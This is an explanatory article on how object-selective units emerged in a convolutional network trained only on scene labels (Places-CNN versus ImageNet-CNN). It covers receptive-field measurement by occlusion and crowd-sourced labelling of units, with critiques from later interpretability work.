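# Object detector units in neural networks trained only to classify scenes

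## The finding and the two networks behind it

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that learns to recognise images from labelled examples. It consists of thousands of simple computing elements called units, arranged in layers. Training adjusts all the units together until the network labels most images correctly. Nobody decides in advance what each unit will respond to, so finding out requires examining the network after training.

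In 2014, five researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied a network trained to classify scenes (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). It had learned from millions of photographs, each labelled with a kind of scene, such as "bedroom" or "office", but not with the objects in it. In one of the later layers, the researchers found units whose strongest responses came mostly from beds, or lamps, or people. Their paper, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2015, calls these units object detectors. Critics reserve that term for a unit that responds to most instances of an object and rarely to anything else, so "object unit" is a safer name for what the study found.

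Zhou and colleagues also claimed that the scene network has more object units than the same network trained on object labels, and that one pass through it can both classify a scene and locate some of its objects. The MIT News announcement, *Object recognition for free*, described the early layers as tuned to geometric patterns and the higher layers as apparently picking out classes of objects.

Supporting this claim about a trained network takes several steps. Researchers first have to work out which part of an image activates a unit, since a unit that fires on bedrooms may be responding to the bed, the carpet or the window. They then have to name what those parts have in common and count how many units detect objects. They also need to check the names against images in which people have outlined every object, because a unit that fires on beds may fire on many other things too. Even a unit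 that passes this check may contribute nothing to the network's answers, so researchers need to remove the unit, or the object from the image, and see what changes. Finally, they need to examine networks that learned from something else before crediting the scene labels with the result.

### Units, activation maps and pooling

Take an image five pixels wide and five high, dark (0) in its two left-hand columns and bright (1) in the other three. Take a filter, which is a small grid of weights, here two by two, with −1 in the left column and +1 in the right. Lay the filter over the top-left corner of the image, multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it and add up the four products. Then slide the filter along by one pixel and repeat until it has covered the whole image:

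$$
\begin{bmatrix}0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1&1\end{bmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{\text{filter}}\;
\begin{bmatrix}0&2&0&0\\0&2&0&0\\0&2&0&0\\0&2&0&0\end{bmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{\text{pooling}}\;
\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{bmatrix}
$$

The filter is one unit, and the four-by-four grid is its activation map for this image. The 2s mark where dark changes to bright. A change from bright to dark would produce −2, which the network replaces with 0, a step known as rectification. So this unit responds only to edges that go from dark to bright.

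Pooling, the second arrow, divides the activation map into blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. If the boundary in the image moves one pixel to the left, the rows of the activation map change from 0, 2, 0, 0 to 2, 0, 0, 0, but the pooled map stays the same. Pooling therefore preserves the presence of a pattern but loses some information about its position.

Each layer has many filters, each of which produces an activation map. A filter in the second layer takes input from a small patch of all the first layer's maps, so it can respond to combinations, such as a vertical edge meeting a horizontal one. Each later layer combines the previous layer's outputs and draws on a larger area of the image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard networks of the time in the same way. Their layers filter and rectify, and some then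 pool and rescale. The last few layers are fully connected, so each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below and gives a single number for the whole image. The final layer has one output per category, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1.

Training begins with random weights. For each image, the network assigns a probability to every label, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct one. If the network gives the label "bedroom" a probability of 0.2 for a bedroom photograph, the loss is 1.61; at 0.8 it is 0.22. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would change the loss, and the training procedure repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, using one batch of images at a time.

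Besides the pixels of a photograph, the network receives only the index of the correct category in a list. The index doesn't include the word "bedroom" or indicate that the room contains a bed, or where the bed is. Training rewards any internal response that helps to separate bedrooms from the other categories. A unit that detects beds would help, but so might one that responds to the texture of bedclothes or the general layout of an indoor room, and the labels alone don't favour one over another.

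### Places-CNN and ImageNet-CNN

The scene photographs came from a database that Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues had built shortly before and described in *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database* (2014). They took scene categories from SUN, an older and much smaller collection, combined each name with 696 adjectives ("messy kitchen", "misty coast") and entered the phrases into three image search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then answered yes or no to questions such as whether a downloaded image showed a living room. Images that received a yes went through a second round. Each batch of 750 images also contained 60 with known answers, and the researchers kept a worker's batch only if the worker got at least 90% of those right. The finished database had 7,076,580 images in 476 categories, and the network was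 trained on images from the 205 largest.

The researchers also removed near-duplicates between Places and SUN, which matters later, because SUN supplies the annotated images for checking the units.

The scene network was trained without object labels, but some of its 205 scene categories, including windmill, lighthouse, phone booth, fountain and water tower, are more or less names of objects. Beds, lamps and people have no such category, so a unit for lamps would be a much more surprising discovery than a unit for windmills.

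The team trained Places-CNN on 2,448,873 photographs from this set for 300,000 steps, which took about six days on one graphics processor. The comparison network, ImageNet-CNN, was trained on 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a database organised mainly around objects. ImageNet also includes some scenes. When the team later merged the two training sets and dropped the overlapping scene categories from ImageNet, 1,183 of 1,205 categories remained, which implies that 22 of ImageNet's 1,000 were scenes also found in Places.

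Both networks use the architecture usually called AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in 2012. Each was trained from scratch on only its own dataset, so differences between their units should come mainly from the images and the labels.

| Layer | Units | Size of each activation map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 96 | 55 × 55 |
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 |
| conv2 | 256 | 27 × 27 |
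| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 |
| fc6 | 4,096 | single value |
| fc7 | 4,096 | single value |

The pooling rows add no new units; pool5 holds the 256 units of conv5 after pooling. Most of the reported object units are in pool5, the last layer that preserves the rough image location of each response.

Places-CNN ranks the correct category first for 50.0% of its test photographs (its top-1 accuracy), compared with about 0.5% for guessing. ImageNet-CNN reaches 57.4% on ImageNet's own categories. The two accuracies can't be used to rank the networks because they come from different tests with different numbers of categories. By October 2016, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) had reported a best result of 64.10% on the Places-CNN test in *Places*. Some of the remaining error is probably due to ambiguous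 categories, since the same article describes photographs that shade from field into forest, and workers who mixed up ponds and lakes.

To test ImageNet-CNN on scenes, the researchers kept its weights fixed, recorded its internal responses to Places photographs, and trained a linear support vector machine on them. This simple classifier scores each category by a weighted sum of the responses. The classifier reached 40.8% on the scene test, compared with 50.0% for Places-CNN. That gap overstates the difference in what the two networks' features contain, because Places-CNN could adjust every layer using 2.4 million scene photographs, while the linear classifier could adjust only its own weights using about a million (5,000 per category).

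In the database paper, Zhou and colleagues compared the networks more evenly by fitting the same kind of linear classifier to the fc7 responses of both. On SUN397, a scene benchmark, accuracy was 54.3% with Places-CNN's responses and 42.6% with ImageNet-CNN's. On Caltech256, an object benchmark, the order reversed, with 45.6% for Places-CNN and 67.2% for ImageNet-CNN. The two training sets therefore produced different features at the top of the network, each better suited to the kind of image it was learned from. These results don't show whether any particular unit responds to lamps.

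### Which images activate each layer

The 2014 study opens with a coarse comparison of the two networks. Zhou and colleagues ran 100,000 images from ImageNet's test set and 108,000 scene photographs from SUN through both networks. For each layer, they picked the 100 images that produced the highest total activation and counted how many came from ImageNet.

If a layer had no bias toward either dataset, about 48 of its top 100 images would come from ImageNet, give or take 5 by chance. At pool2 the counts were 55 for ImageNet-CNN and 47 for Places-CNN, which are hard to distinguish from no bias. At fc7 they were 78 and 24. The paper reports a significant difference from conv4 upwards but doesn't name a statistical test.

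So the early layers of the two networks respond most strongly to similar images, while each network's later layers respond most strongly to the kind of image that network was trained on. This is weak evidence about objects because the measure pools all the units in a layer, so it can't distinguish a layer full of lamp and bed units from one full of units that each respond to an entire room. The measure also uses only 100 of about 208,000 images, and the two image sources differ in framing and composition as well as subject.

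Results in the same group's database paper had seemed to be evidence against object units in Places-CNN. For each unit, the group averaged the 100 images that activated it most strongly into one blurred picture. From pool2 upwards, ImageNet-CNN's units increasingly produced pictures that looked like object-shaped blobs, while more of Places-CNN's units produced pictures that looked like landscapes. Averaging whole images would probably hide a lamp unit, because the lamps are in a different place in each photograph and only the common layout of the rooms survives. Finding object units required a method that first locates the part of each image that the unit responds to.

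### What researchers thought units did before 2014

Several groups had already reported units that seemed to represent something recognisable. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, found one selective for faces in a network that learned from video frames without any labels. Zeiler and Fergus used a network trained on ImageNet and displayed the nine strongest activations for a sample of units in each layer, along with reconstructions of the pixels responsible. Layer 2 responded to corners and edges, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs. In one test photograph the most active layer-5 unit picked out human faces, although the network's classification depended on the dog in the picture. The image patches alone could be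 misleading. Those for one layer-5 unit seemed to have little in common, and only the reconstructions showed that the unit was responding to the grass in the background.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, doubted that single units deserved this attention. A layer's responses to an image $x$ form a list of numbers, $\phi(x)$, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Finding the images that most activate unit $i$ means maximising $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $e_i$ is the direction of that unit's axis. Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$, which mixes all the units in arbitrary proportions. The images that maximised $\langle \phi(x), v \rangle$ also seemed to share a theme, both for a small network that reads handwritten digits and for AlexNet. The team concluded that the meaning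 lies in the space as a whole and that individual units have no special status.

If that is right, a row of similar-looking top images is no evidence that a unit is special. But the comparison was made by judging by eye that rows of images were alike. Nobody scored how consistent the themes were, so the experiment could have missed a real advantage for single units.

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) looked for "grandmother cells", a neuroscience term for cells that respond to one very specific thing, such as a grandmother's face. By their definition, a cat unit fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else. They pointed out that top images can't establish this, because even if a unit's ten strongest images are all cats, its response to every other cat remains unknown. So they scored each of the 256 units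 in the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet as a classifier for each of 20 object classes. They found good single units for only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats.

For the rest, they counted how many units a linear classifier needed to reach 90% of the performance it had with all 256. It needed 15 for people, 20 for cats, and 100 each for cows and sofas; the median across classes was 40. They called this a distributed code, meaning that a group of units together, rather than any single unit, identifies the object.

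Zhou and colleagues noted that Agrawal's group and Szegedy's had both studied networks trained on ImageNet, where the labels are objects and the useful pieces are parts of objects, for which no agreed list exists. In a network trained on scenes, the useful pieces are objects, which have names. The scene result is therefore compatible with a distributed code, in which several object units together identify a bedroom.

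The debate over single units and directions continued. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites later work in which unit directions matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. This counts against the strong form of Szegedy's conclusion but doesn't make units the best choice. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives a main reason many researchers still prefer directions, which is that single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

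## Measuring the image region that drives a unit

The theoretical receptive field of a pool5 unit is the whole area of the image that can influence the unit. Researchers can calculate it from the network's design. It usually contains a smaller area, the empirical receptive field, where changing the pixels noticeably changes the unit's response. Finding this smaller area takes an experiment, which Zhou and colleagues ran because they expected the empirical field to be a better guide to what each unit had learned.

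### The largest area a unit can draw on

A conv1 unit has an 11 × 11 filter, so each of its responses depends on a square of 11 × 11 pixels. The filter moves four pixels between one response and the next (a stride of 4), so neighbouring responses depend on squares that start four pixels apart. A pool1 response is the largest value in a 3 × 3 block of these. The block extends two steps of four pixels beyond a single square, so the field is 11 + 8 = 19 pixels on each side. Every later layer enlarges the field in the same way:

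$$
r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\; s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1}
$$

Here $r_l$ is the side length of the field at layer $l$, $k_l$ is the size of that layer's filter or pooling block, and $s_1$ to $s_{l-1}$ are the strides of the layers before it. The calculation starts from a single pixel, $r_0 = 1$.

| Layer | Filter size | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Theoretical field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
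| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 163 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 195 |

These match the values that Zhou and colleagues give for the five layers they studied: 19, 67, 99, 131 and 195 pixels.

The input image is 227 pixels on each side, so a pool5 field covers up to 74% of it. An area that large contains most of the bedroom, so it can't show whether the unit responds to the bed. Neighbouring pool5 positions are 32 pixels apart, and only the middle four of the 36 have a theoretical field that lies wholly inside the image.

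Papers use "effective receptive field" for two different areas. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses it for the theoretical area calculated here, while most later work uses it for the smaller area that matters in practice.

### Covering the image piece by piece

Neurophysiologists often locate the receptive field of a visual neuron with simple stimuli such as spots of light or bars, and Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes this as valid for early visual areas. It's less promising for a pool5 unit, which may respond weakly to any spot or bar. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from photographs that already activated the unit strongly, and then damaging them a little at a time:

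1. They ran a mixed set of about 200,000 scene and object images, like the one in their layer comparison, through the network and kept the K images that gave the unit its highest activations.
2. They made many copies of each of these images and covered a different spot in each copy with a small randomised patch of 11 × 11 pixels. The spots lay on a grid with a spacing of 3 pixels.
3. They ran every copy through the network and recorded how far the unit's activation moved from its value on the undamaged image.
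4. They assembled these changes into a discrepancy map, which has high values wherever covering the image made a large difference.
5. They shifted each discrepancy map so that the position of the unit's maximum response fell at the centre, then averaged the K shifted maps.

The patch fits in (227 − 11)/3 + 1 = 73 positions along each side of the image, giving 73 × 73 = 5,329 copies of the image; the paper gives about 5,000. Zhou and colleagues don't state K, but their diagram of the procedure shows discrepancy maps for 10 images. With K = 10, one unit needs 53,290 runs of the network, and the 256 units of pool5 need up to 13.6 million. The total is lower if units share top images, because a single run gives the response of every unit.

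Without the shift in the last step, averaging would blur away objects that appear in different places, as the whole-image averages probably did. If a lamp unit peaks in the second column of the pool5 grid for one photograph and in the fifth column for another, the two regions that drive it are about 96 pixels apart. Averaging the unshifted maps would give two faint blobs. Aligning the peaks first makes the blobs overlap, and whatever is particular to one photograph tends to average out.

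It is unclear from the description whether the change in activation is measured at the unit's peak position or summed over its activation map. In a photograph with two lamps, covering the weaker lamp would change the total but might not change the peak. *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) gives pseudo-code for a version that sums absolute differences over the whole activation map. It also saves computation by placing patches only in a central region, at least half a theoretical receptive field from every edge. For pool5 in a 227-pixel image, that would leave a square only 32 pixels wide, so the shortcut wouldn't suit Places-CNN.

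### The measured sizes

Zhou and colleagues treated each field as a square and reported the length of its side in pixels:

| Layer | Theoretical | Places-CNN | ImageNet-CNN | Places-CNN field as share of theoretical area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 88% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 31% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 28% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 21% |
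| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 14% |

At pool1 the theoretical and empirical receptive fields are nearly the same size. By pool5 the theoretical field is ten times as wide as at pool1, while the empirical field is only four times as wide, at 72 pixels. A square of that width covers about a tenth of the image, which is small enough to separate a lamp from the bed next to it in many photographs.

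The two networks have almost the same field sizes. Their averages at pool5 differ by 1.7 pixels, and if the spreads in the table are standard deviations over all 256 units, the uncertainty in that difference is about 1.8 pixels. So if Places-CNN has more object units than ImageNet-CNN, field size isn't the cause. Field sizes vary much more between units in the same layer than between the networks. At pool5, the range within one spread of the average is 52 to 92 pixels, a threefold range in area.

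Zhou and colleagues describe these as the "exact" fields of the units, which is too strong. They don't state how large a change had to be for a pixel to count as part of the field, and the measured size depends heavily on that cut-off. If the averaged map falls off from its centre like a bell curve, a cut-off at 5% of the peak gives a field about twice as wide as a cut-off at 50%.

### Why the field is smaller than it could be

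Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain the gap by counting paths. A pixel in the centre of the theoretical field can influence a unit through many intermediate responses, and a pixel at the edge through very few. Take a row of pixels and four layers of filters, each three positions wide with every weight equal to 1. The unit at the top has a theoretical field of nine pixels. The number of paths from each of those pixels to the unit is:

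$$
1,\; 4,\; 10,\; 16,\; 19,\; 16,\; 10,\; 4,\; 1
$$

The central pixel has 19 times as much influence as a pixel at either end. In two dimensions the path counts multiply, so the central pixel has 361 times as much influence as a corner pixel. The middle 5 × 5 block covers 31% of the field and accounts for 77% of the paths.

As layers accumulate, these counts approach a bell curve. For $n$ layers of filters $k$ wide, with equal weights and a stride of 1, Luo and colleagues show that its standard deviation is

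$$
\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}
$$

The theoretical field of a unit after $n$ layers with kernel size $k$ is $n(k-1)+1$ pixels wide. With $k = 3$, going from 5 layers to 20 widens this field from 11 pixels to 41 but only doubles $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the bell curve, from 1.8 to 3.7 pixels. The share of the field that matters shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The team obtained the same shape for random weights, where the bell curve describes the variance of each pixel's influence. Their analysis of networks with rectification needs further assumptions, such as that the gradients are independent of the weights. In simulations the effective field grew as $n^{0.56}$, reasonably close to the predicted $n^{0.5}$.

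The same argument applies roughly to an AlexNet-type network. Each layer adds $(k^2-1)/12$, multiplied by the square of the product of earlier strides, to the variance of the bell curve. At pool5 the sum is 874, so $\sigma$ is 29.6 pixels and the curve is 70 pixels wide at half its height. Zhou and colleagues measured 72. The calculation gives 54 pixels at conv4 and 33 at pool2, where they measured 60 and 37. It is much less accurate at pool1, where it gives 11 pixels and they measured 17.8. The agreement at the later layers shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the calculation treats pooling as averaging and gives every weight the same value, and half height is only one possible cut-off. Still, the calculation suggests that most of the fall from 195 pixels to about 72 would happen in an untrained network. A compact field is therefore weak evidence that a unit has learned to pick out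 a compact object, and Zhou and colleagues give no sizes for an untrained network.

Training enlarges the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a 16-block residual network, a later and much deeper design, to label every pixel of street scenes. The theoretical field of its top layer was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards. They calculated how much the unit's response would change if a single pixel changed by a tiny amount, whereas Zhou's team used occlusion, replacing 121 pixels at once. The two methods can give different results for a pixel if changing it slightly has no effect on the response but occluding it does.

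### Cutting out the regions that people see

The researchers measured the field to produce pictures whose content people could name. At pool5 a unit's activation map has only 6 × 6 positions, and the empirical field determines how much of the image to associate with each one. In outline, the researchers keep the positions where the response exceeds a threshold, lay the unit's field over each of them, and blank out the rest of the image. One active position at pool5 leaves a square visible, about 72 pixels on each side. Two active neighbours, 32 pixels apart, leave a strip of 104 by 72 pixels. If the theoretical field were used instead, a single active position could leave three-quarters of the photograph visible.

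MIT CSAIL lists sample code for this step on its Places project page, where it refers to a unit's "synthetic receptive field". In slides for the talk *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou explains that the team cropped the top-ranked segmented images and sent them to Mechanical Turk workers, who named what the regions had in common.

Any error in the measured field therefore carries over into the names. A field that is too small could make a unit look more like an object detector than it is. For example, a unit might respond to a lamp only when there is a wall behind it and a bedside table below. A tight crop around the lamp hides the table and most of the wall, and a worker who sees 60 such crops will reasonably write "lamp". A field that is too large has the opposite effect because it leaves several objects in each crop, which makes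 the common theme harder to spot.

### Where occlusion misleads

The patch stays the same size at every layer, while the receptive fields grow with depth. At pool1 it covers a third of the theoretical field, so the discrepancy map can't show much detail inside the field. At pool5 it covers about 2% of an average empirical field. If a unit adds up evidence over a whole bed 150 pixels wide and 100 high, the patch hides less than 1% of the bed at a time, so the response barely changes wherever the patch lands, and the map is faint and nearly even. A larger patch would change the response more clearly, but it would blur the edges of the field and hide neighbouring objects along with the one of interest.

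Redundant evidence causes a related failure. A pool5 response is the largest of nine conv5 responses. Suppose the pillow in a photograph produces a conv5 response of 10 and the headboard produces 9 within the same block. Covering the pillow lowers the pool5 response only to 9, and covering the headboard doesn't change it. The map would show a slight dependence on the pillow and none on the headboard, even though covering both could reduce the response to zero. Researchers would have to cover pairs of places to detect this, and 5,329 positions make about 14 million pairs per image.

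The patch also adds random pixels and sharp borders to the image. These can activate early units that the original photograph did not activate, and the changes spread through later layers. A patch at the centre of the image lies within the theoretical field of all 36 pool5 positions. *Making Deep Heatmaps Robust to Partial Occlusions for 3D Object Pose Estimation* (2018) describes a test in which a striped triangle covered part of a cat figurine. In a standard convolutional network, the triangle changed more than 20% of the last activation map and more than 45% of all activations beyond the first fully connected layer. These percentages don't apply to Places-CNN, because the network and occluder were different, but they make it harder to attribute every change in a unit's response to the loss of the pixels under the patch. Repeating each position with several different patches would help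 to separate the two effects.

The choice of photographs can also affect the measured field. The top 10 of 200,000 images are the 0.005% that the unit responds to most strongly, and they may resemble each other in ways that the unit's other images don't. If they all show lamps in close-up, the measured field fits lamps in close-up. A single unit's field can also change with the image. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) finds that, in networks trained to imitate image-smoothing filters, the effective field at a point away from any edge grows with the strength of the smoothing and stays mostly inside the object's boundary, while at a strong edge it remains small at every setting. Filtering images is a very different task from classifying scenes, but the result is a reason to doubt that one fixed field per unit is enough.

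Averaging is a problem even when the individual maps are accurate. Suppose a unit responds to both tall floor lamps and wide ceiling lamps, so half of its maps have a region of 30 × 100 pixels and half have one of 100 × 30. The average has full strength in a central 30 × 30 square and half strength in four arms. A cut-off above one half leaves a square too small for either lamp, while a lower cut-off leaves a cross that fits neither. The reported sizes are calculated as if the region were square, so they don't show this problem. The effect on the labelling study is probably modest, because the activation map also shapes the region shown to people, but the average field isn't a reliable outline of any one object.

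### Deconvolution and thresholding

Other methods need much less computation. Zeiler and Fergus produced the reconstructions described in the previous section with a deconvolutional network, which runs the steps of the trained network in reverse. It keeps one activation, sets the others in that layer to zero, puts each pooled value back at the position it came from, removes negative values and applies the filters in transposed form, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. This takes a single backward pass per image and shows the pattern involved as well as its location. Zhou and colleagues describe their occlusion method as simpler and easy to extend to any convolutional network, which is fair, since it needs only ordinary runs of the network on altered images. Occlusion also has the advantage of being an intervention, because it measures what happens to the unit when part of the image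 is hidden, whereas a reconstruction is calculated from the intact image. Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion too, sliding a grey square over images to see how the classification changed.

The same MIT group later dropped the occlusion step. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) enlarge the activation map to the size of the image by bilinear upsampling, which fills the gaps between grid positions with weighted averages of the nearest values. They then highlight the pixels where the activation exceeds a threshold, chosen so that only 1% of the unit's activations across all positions and images exceed it. Zhou, Bau and Torralba use 0.5% in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*. One run per image produces the activation maps for every unit, so researchers can apply the method to whole networks and compare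 the highlighted regions with annotated objects. It also works for networks that generate images, which have no input photograph to cover.

The saving relies on the assumption that a response at a grid position is due to the part of the image directly beneath it. If a unit's field were off-centre, the re-centred discrepancy map would show the offset, but the upsampled map would highlight the wrong place. The smooth outlines also look more precise than they are, because positions in the conv5 map of an AlexNet-type network are 16 pixels apart and any finer detail comes from interpolation.

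A fixed percentage also makes the size of the highlighted region depend on how common the object is. With a 1% threshold, a unit that exceeds it in one image out of 20 highlights a fifth of each of those images on average, while a unit that exceeds it in one out of five highlights a twentieth. Two units that respond to objects of the same size can therefore have highlighted regions of very different sizes. Occlusion avoids this problem because it measures each unit's field on that unit's own top images.

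## Asking people to name what a unit responds to

Cropped images show which regions drive a unit, but a person still has to work out what the regions have in common. Zhou and colleagues gave this task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace they had used to check the Places photographs. They expected that using people who knew nothing about the networks would reduce bias. This is sensible, because a researcher who hopes to find a unit that detects lamps can't judge the images impartially.

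### The labelling task

For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cropped to the regions that drove the response, and did three things:

1. The worker typed the theme that the images shared, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines".
2. The worker marked the images that didn't fit the theme.
3. The worker assigned the theme to one of six levels.

The levels run from simple elements and colours (horizontal lines, blue) through materials and textures (wood, square grid), regions and surfaces (road, grass), object parts (head, leg) and objects (car, person) to scenes (kitchen, corridor). The five layers studied have a total of 1,376 units in each network. Labelling every unit in both networks once would require looking at about 165,000 cropped images.

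As a quality check, the researchers planted three images with strongly negative scores for the unit. Workers had to mark all three as misfits before they could submit the task.

### Precision and the 75% rule

The precision of a unit is the share of its top images that fit the name the worker gave it. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lamp unit, whose precision would be 50/60, or 0.83, if 50 of its 60 top images fit "lamp". Zhou and colleagues kept only units with a precision above 75%, so more than 45 of the 60 images had to fit. Around 60% of the units in each layer passed, which would be about 154 of the 256 units in pool5.

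Gale and colleagues describe this cut-off as the definition of an object detector. But a unit for "blue" can pass it as well as a unit for lamps, so the 60% includes units for every kind of theme, and the number of object units is smaller.

The worker who judges how well a name fits a unit also chooses the name, and a vaguer name is easier to fit. Suppose a unit's 60 crops show 40 lamps, 14 candles and 6 other things. A worker could reasonably name the unit "lamp" or "light", but its precision would be 0.67 under "lamp", which fails, and 0.90 under "light", which passes.

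Workers' mistakes in marking images also change a unit's score. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid Mechanical Turk workers to pick out the images that contained a clear concept, such as a lizard, and measured an error rate of about 13%. If Zhou's workers had made mistakes at that rate in both directions, a unit with 50 fitting images out of 60 would have scored 44.8 on average (87% of the 50 plus 13% of the other 10) and narrowly missed the cut-off.

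In Zhou's task, though, most mistakes probably raised a unit's score. Workers marked only the images that didn't fit, so any misfit they overlooked counted as a fit. If a worker overlooks half of the misfits, a unit with 30 fitting images is scored as having 45. The planted images offer little protection against this, because they come from the opposite end of the unit's range and should be much easier to spot than a vase among lamps. The 60% pass rate may therefore be too high.

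### How the six levels are distributed

Zhou and colleagues found that, in both networks, units for simple elements and colours are more common in pool1 and pool2, while units for objects and scenes are more common in conv4 and pool5. Places-CNN has more object and scene units than ImageNet-CNN, which has more units for object parts and for simple elements and colours. The part units in ImageNet-CNN peak around conv4.

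This fits the team's view that each network learns the pieces that its training labels require, but the framing of the photographs may also contribute. A typical pool5 unit has an empirical field of about the same size in both networks. In a close-up of a dog, a region of that size might cover only the face, while in a photograph of a bedroom it might cover an entire lamp. Workers would classify the first unit as detecting an object part and the second as detecting an object, even if the two units worked in much the same way. The workers' labels alone can't separate these explanations.

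The 2014 paper shows these distributions only as charts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, later published counts for the scene-trained network. They showed the human-written names to raters, who said whether each name was valid, and counted only the units whose names passed:

| Layer | Units with an accepted name | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
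| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours and textures fall from 96% of the accepted names at conv1 to 18% at conv5, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. The trend agrees with the 2014 charts. The share of units with an accepted name ranges from 49% at conv2 to 76% at conv5, so "around 60%" understates the variation.

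The 109 object units at conv3 are surprising, because the average empirical field there is only 52 pixels wide. The categories may be part of the reason. The 2017 list has no level for regions and surfaces, so some themes such as "grass" and "road" were probably counted as objects.

### Why the workers typed their own words

Zhou and colleagues let workers write anything because a dictionary of allowed terms could bias the answers or hide interesting properties. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues instead used a program to match units against a fixed list of 1,197 labelled visual concepts. They acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it responds to something recognisable that isn't on the list. The two approaches can also disagree about the same unit. The program matched one conv4 unit of Places-CNN to "crosswalk", where people had written "horizontal lines", and another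 to a chequered texture, where people had written "windows".

When workers answer in free text, somebody has to decide which words mean the same thing. If one worker writes "sofa" and another "couch", counting identical words would miss the agreement. To compare the units with annotated photographs, Zhou's team mapped the workers' words by hand to the object categories of the SUN database, but did not publish their rules. Someone mapping "chandelier", "lampshade" and "light" has to choose between one category and three, which changes the number of lamp units. In one loose mapping, Gale and colleagues counted "beer", "glass" and "drink" as agreement on a single object, although they note that most answers needed far less interpretation.

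Free-text answers also don't prevent people from naming a theme that isn't there. The task asked workers to identify the common theme, which assumes there is one. The paper describes no option for answering "nothing", so a worker who saw no theme apparently had to invent one and then mark many images as not fitting it.

In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), Oikarinen and Weng tested how easily people accept a theme. They asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, both a program's descriptions of units and descriptions picked at random. The program's descriptions averaged 3.57 and the random ones 2.61, slightly below the neutral midpoint. The workers could tell the two apart, but they rated the random descriptions too generously.

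The 2017 follow-up gives more support to Zhou's names. A second group of raters accepted 91% of the human-written names at conv5, compared with 71% of the program's names for the same units. The raters didn't know which names came from people, and they accepted fewer of the program's names, so they weren't simply accepting everything. In earlier layers, they accepted between 76% and 83% of the human names. All the human names had already passed one check, so the rejections at the second also show how much a verdict depends on the rater.

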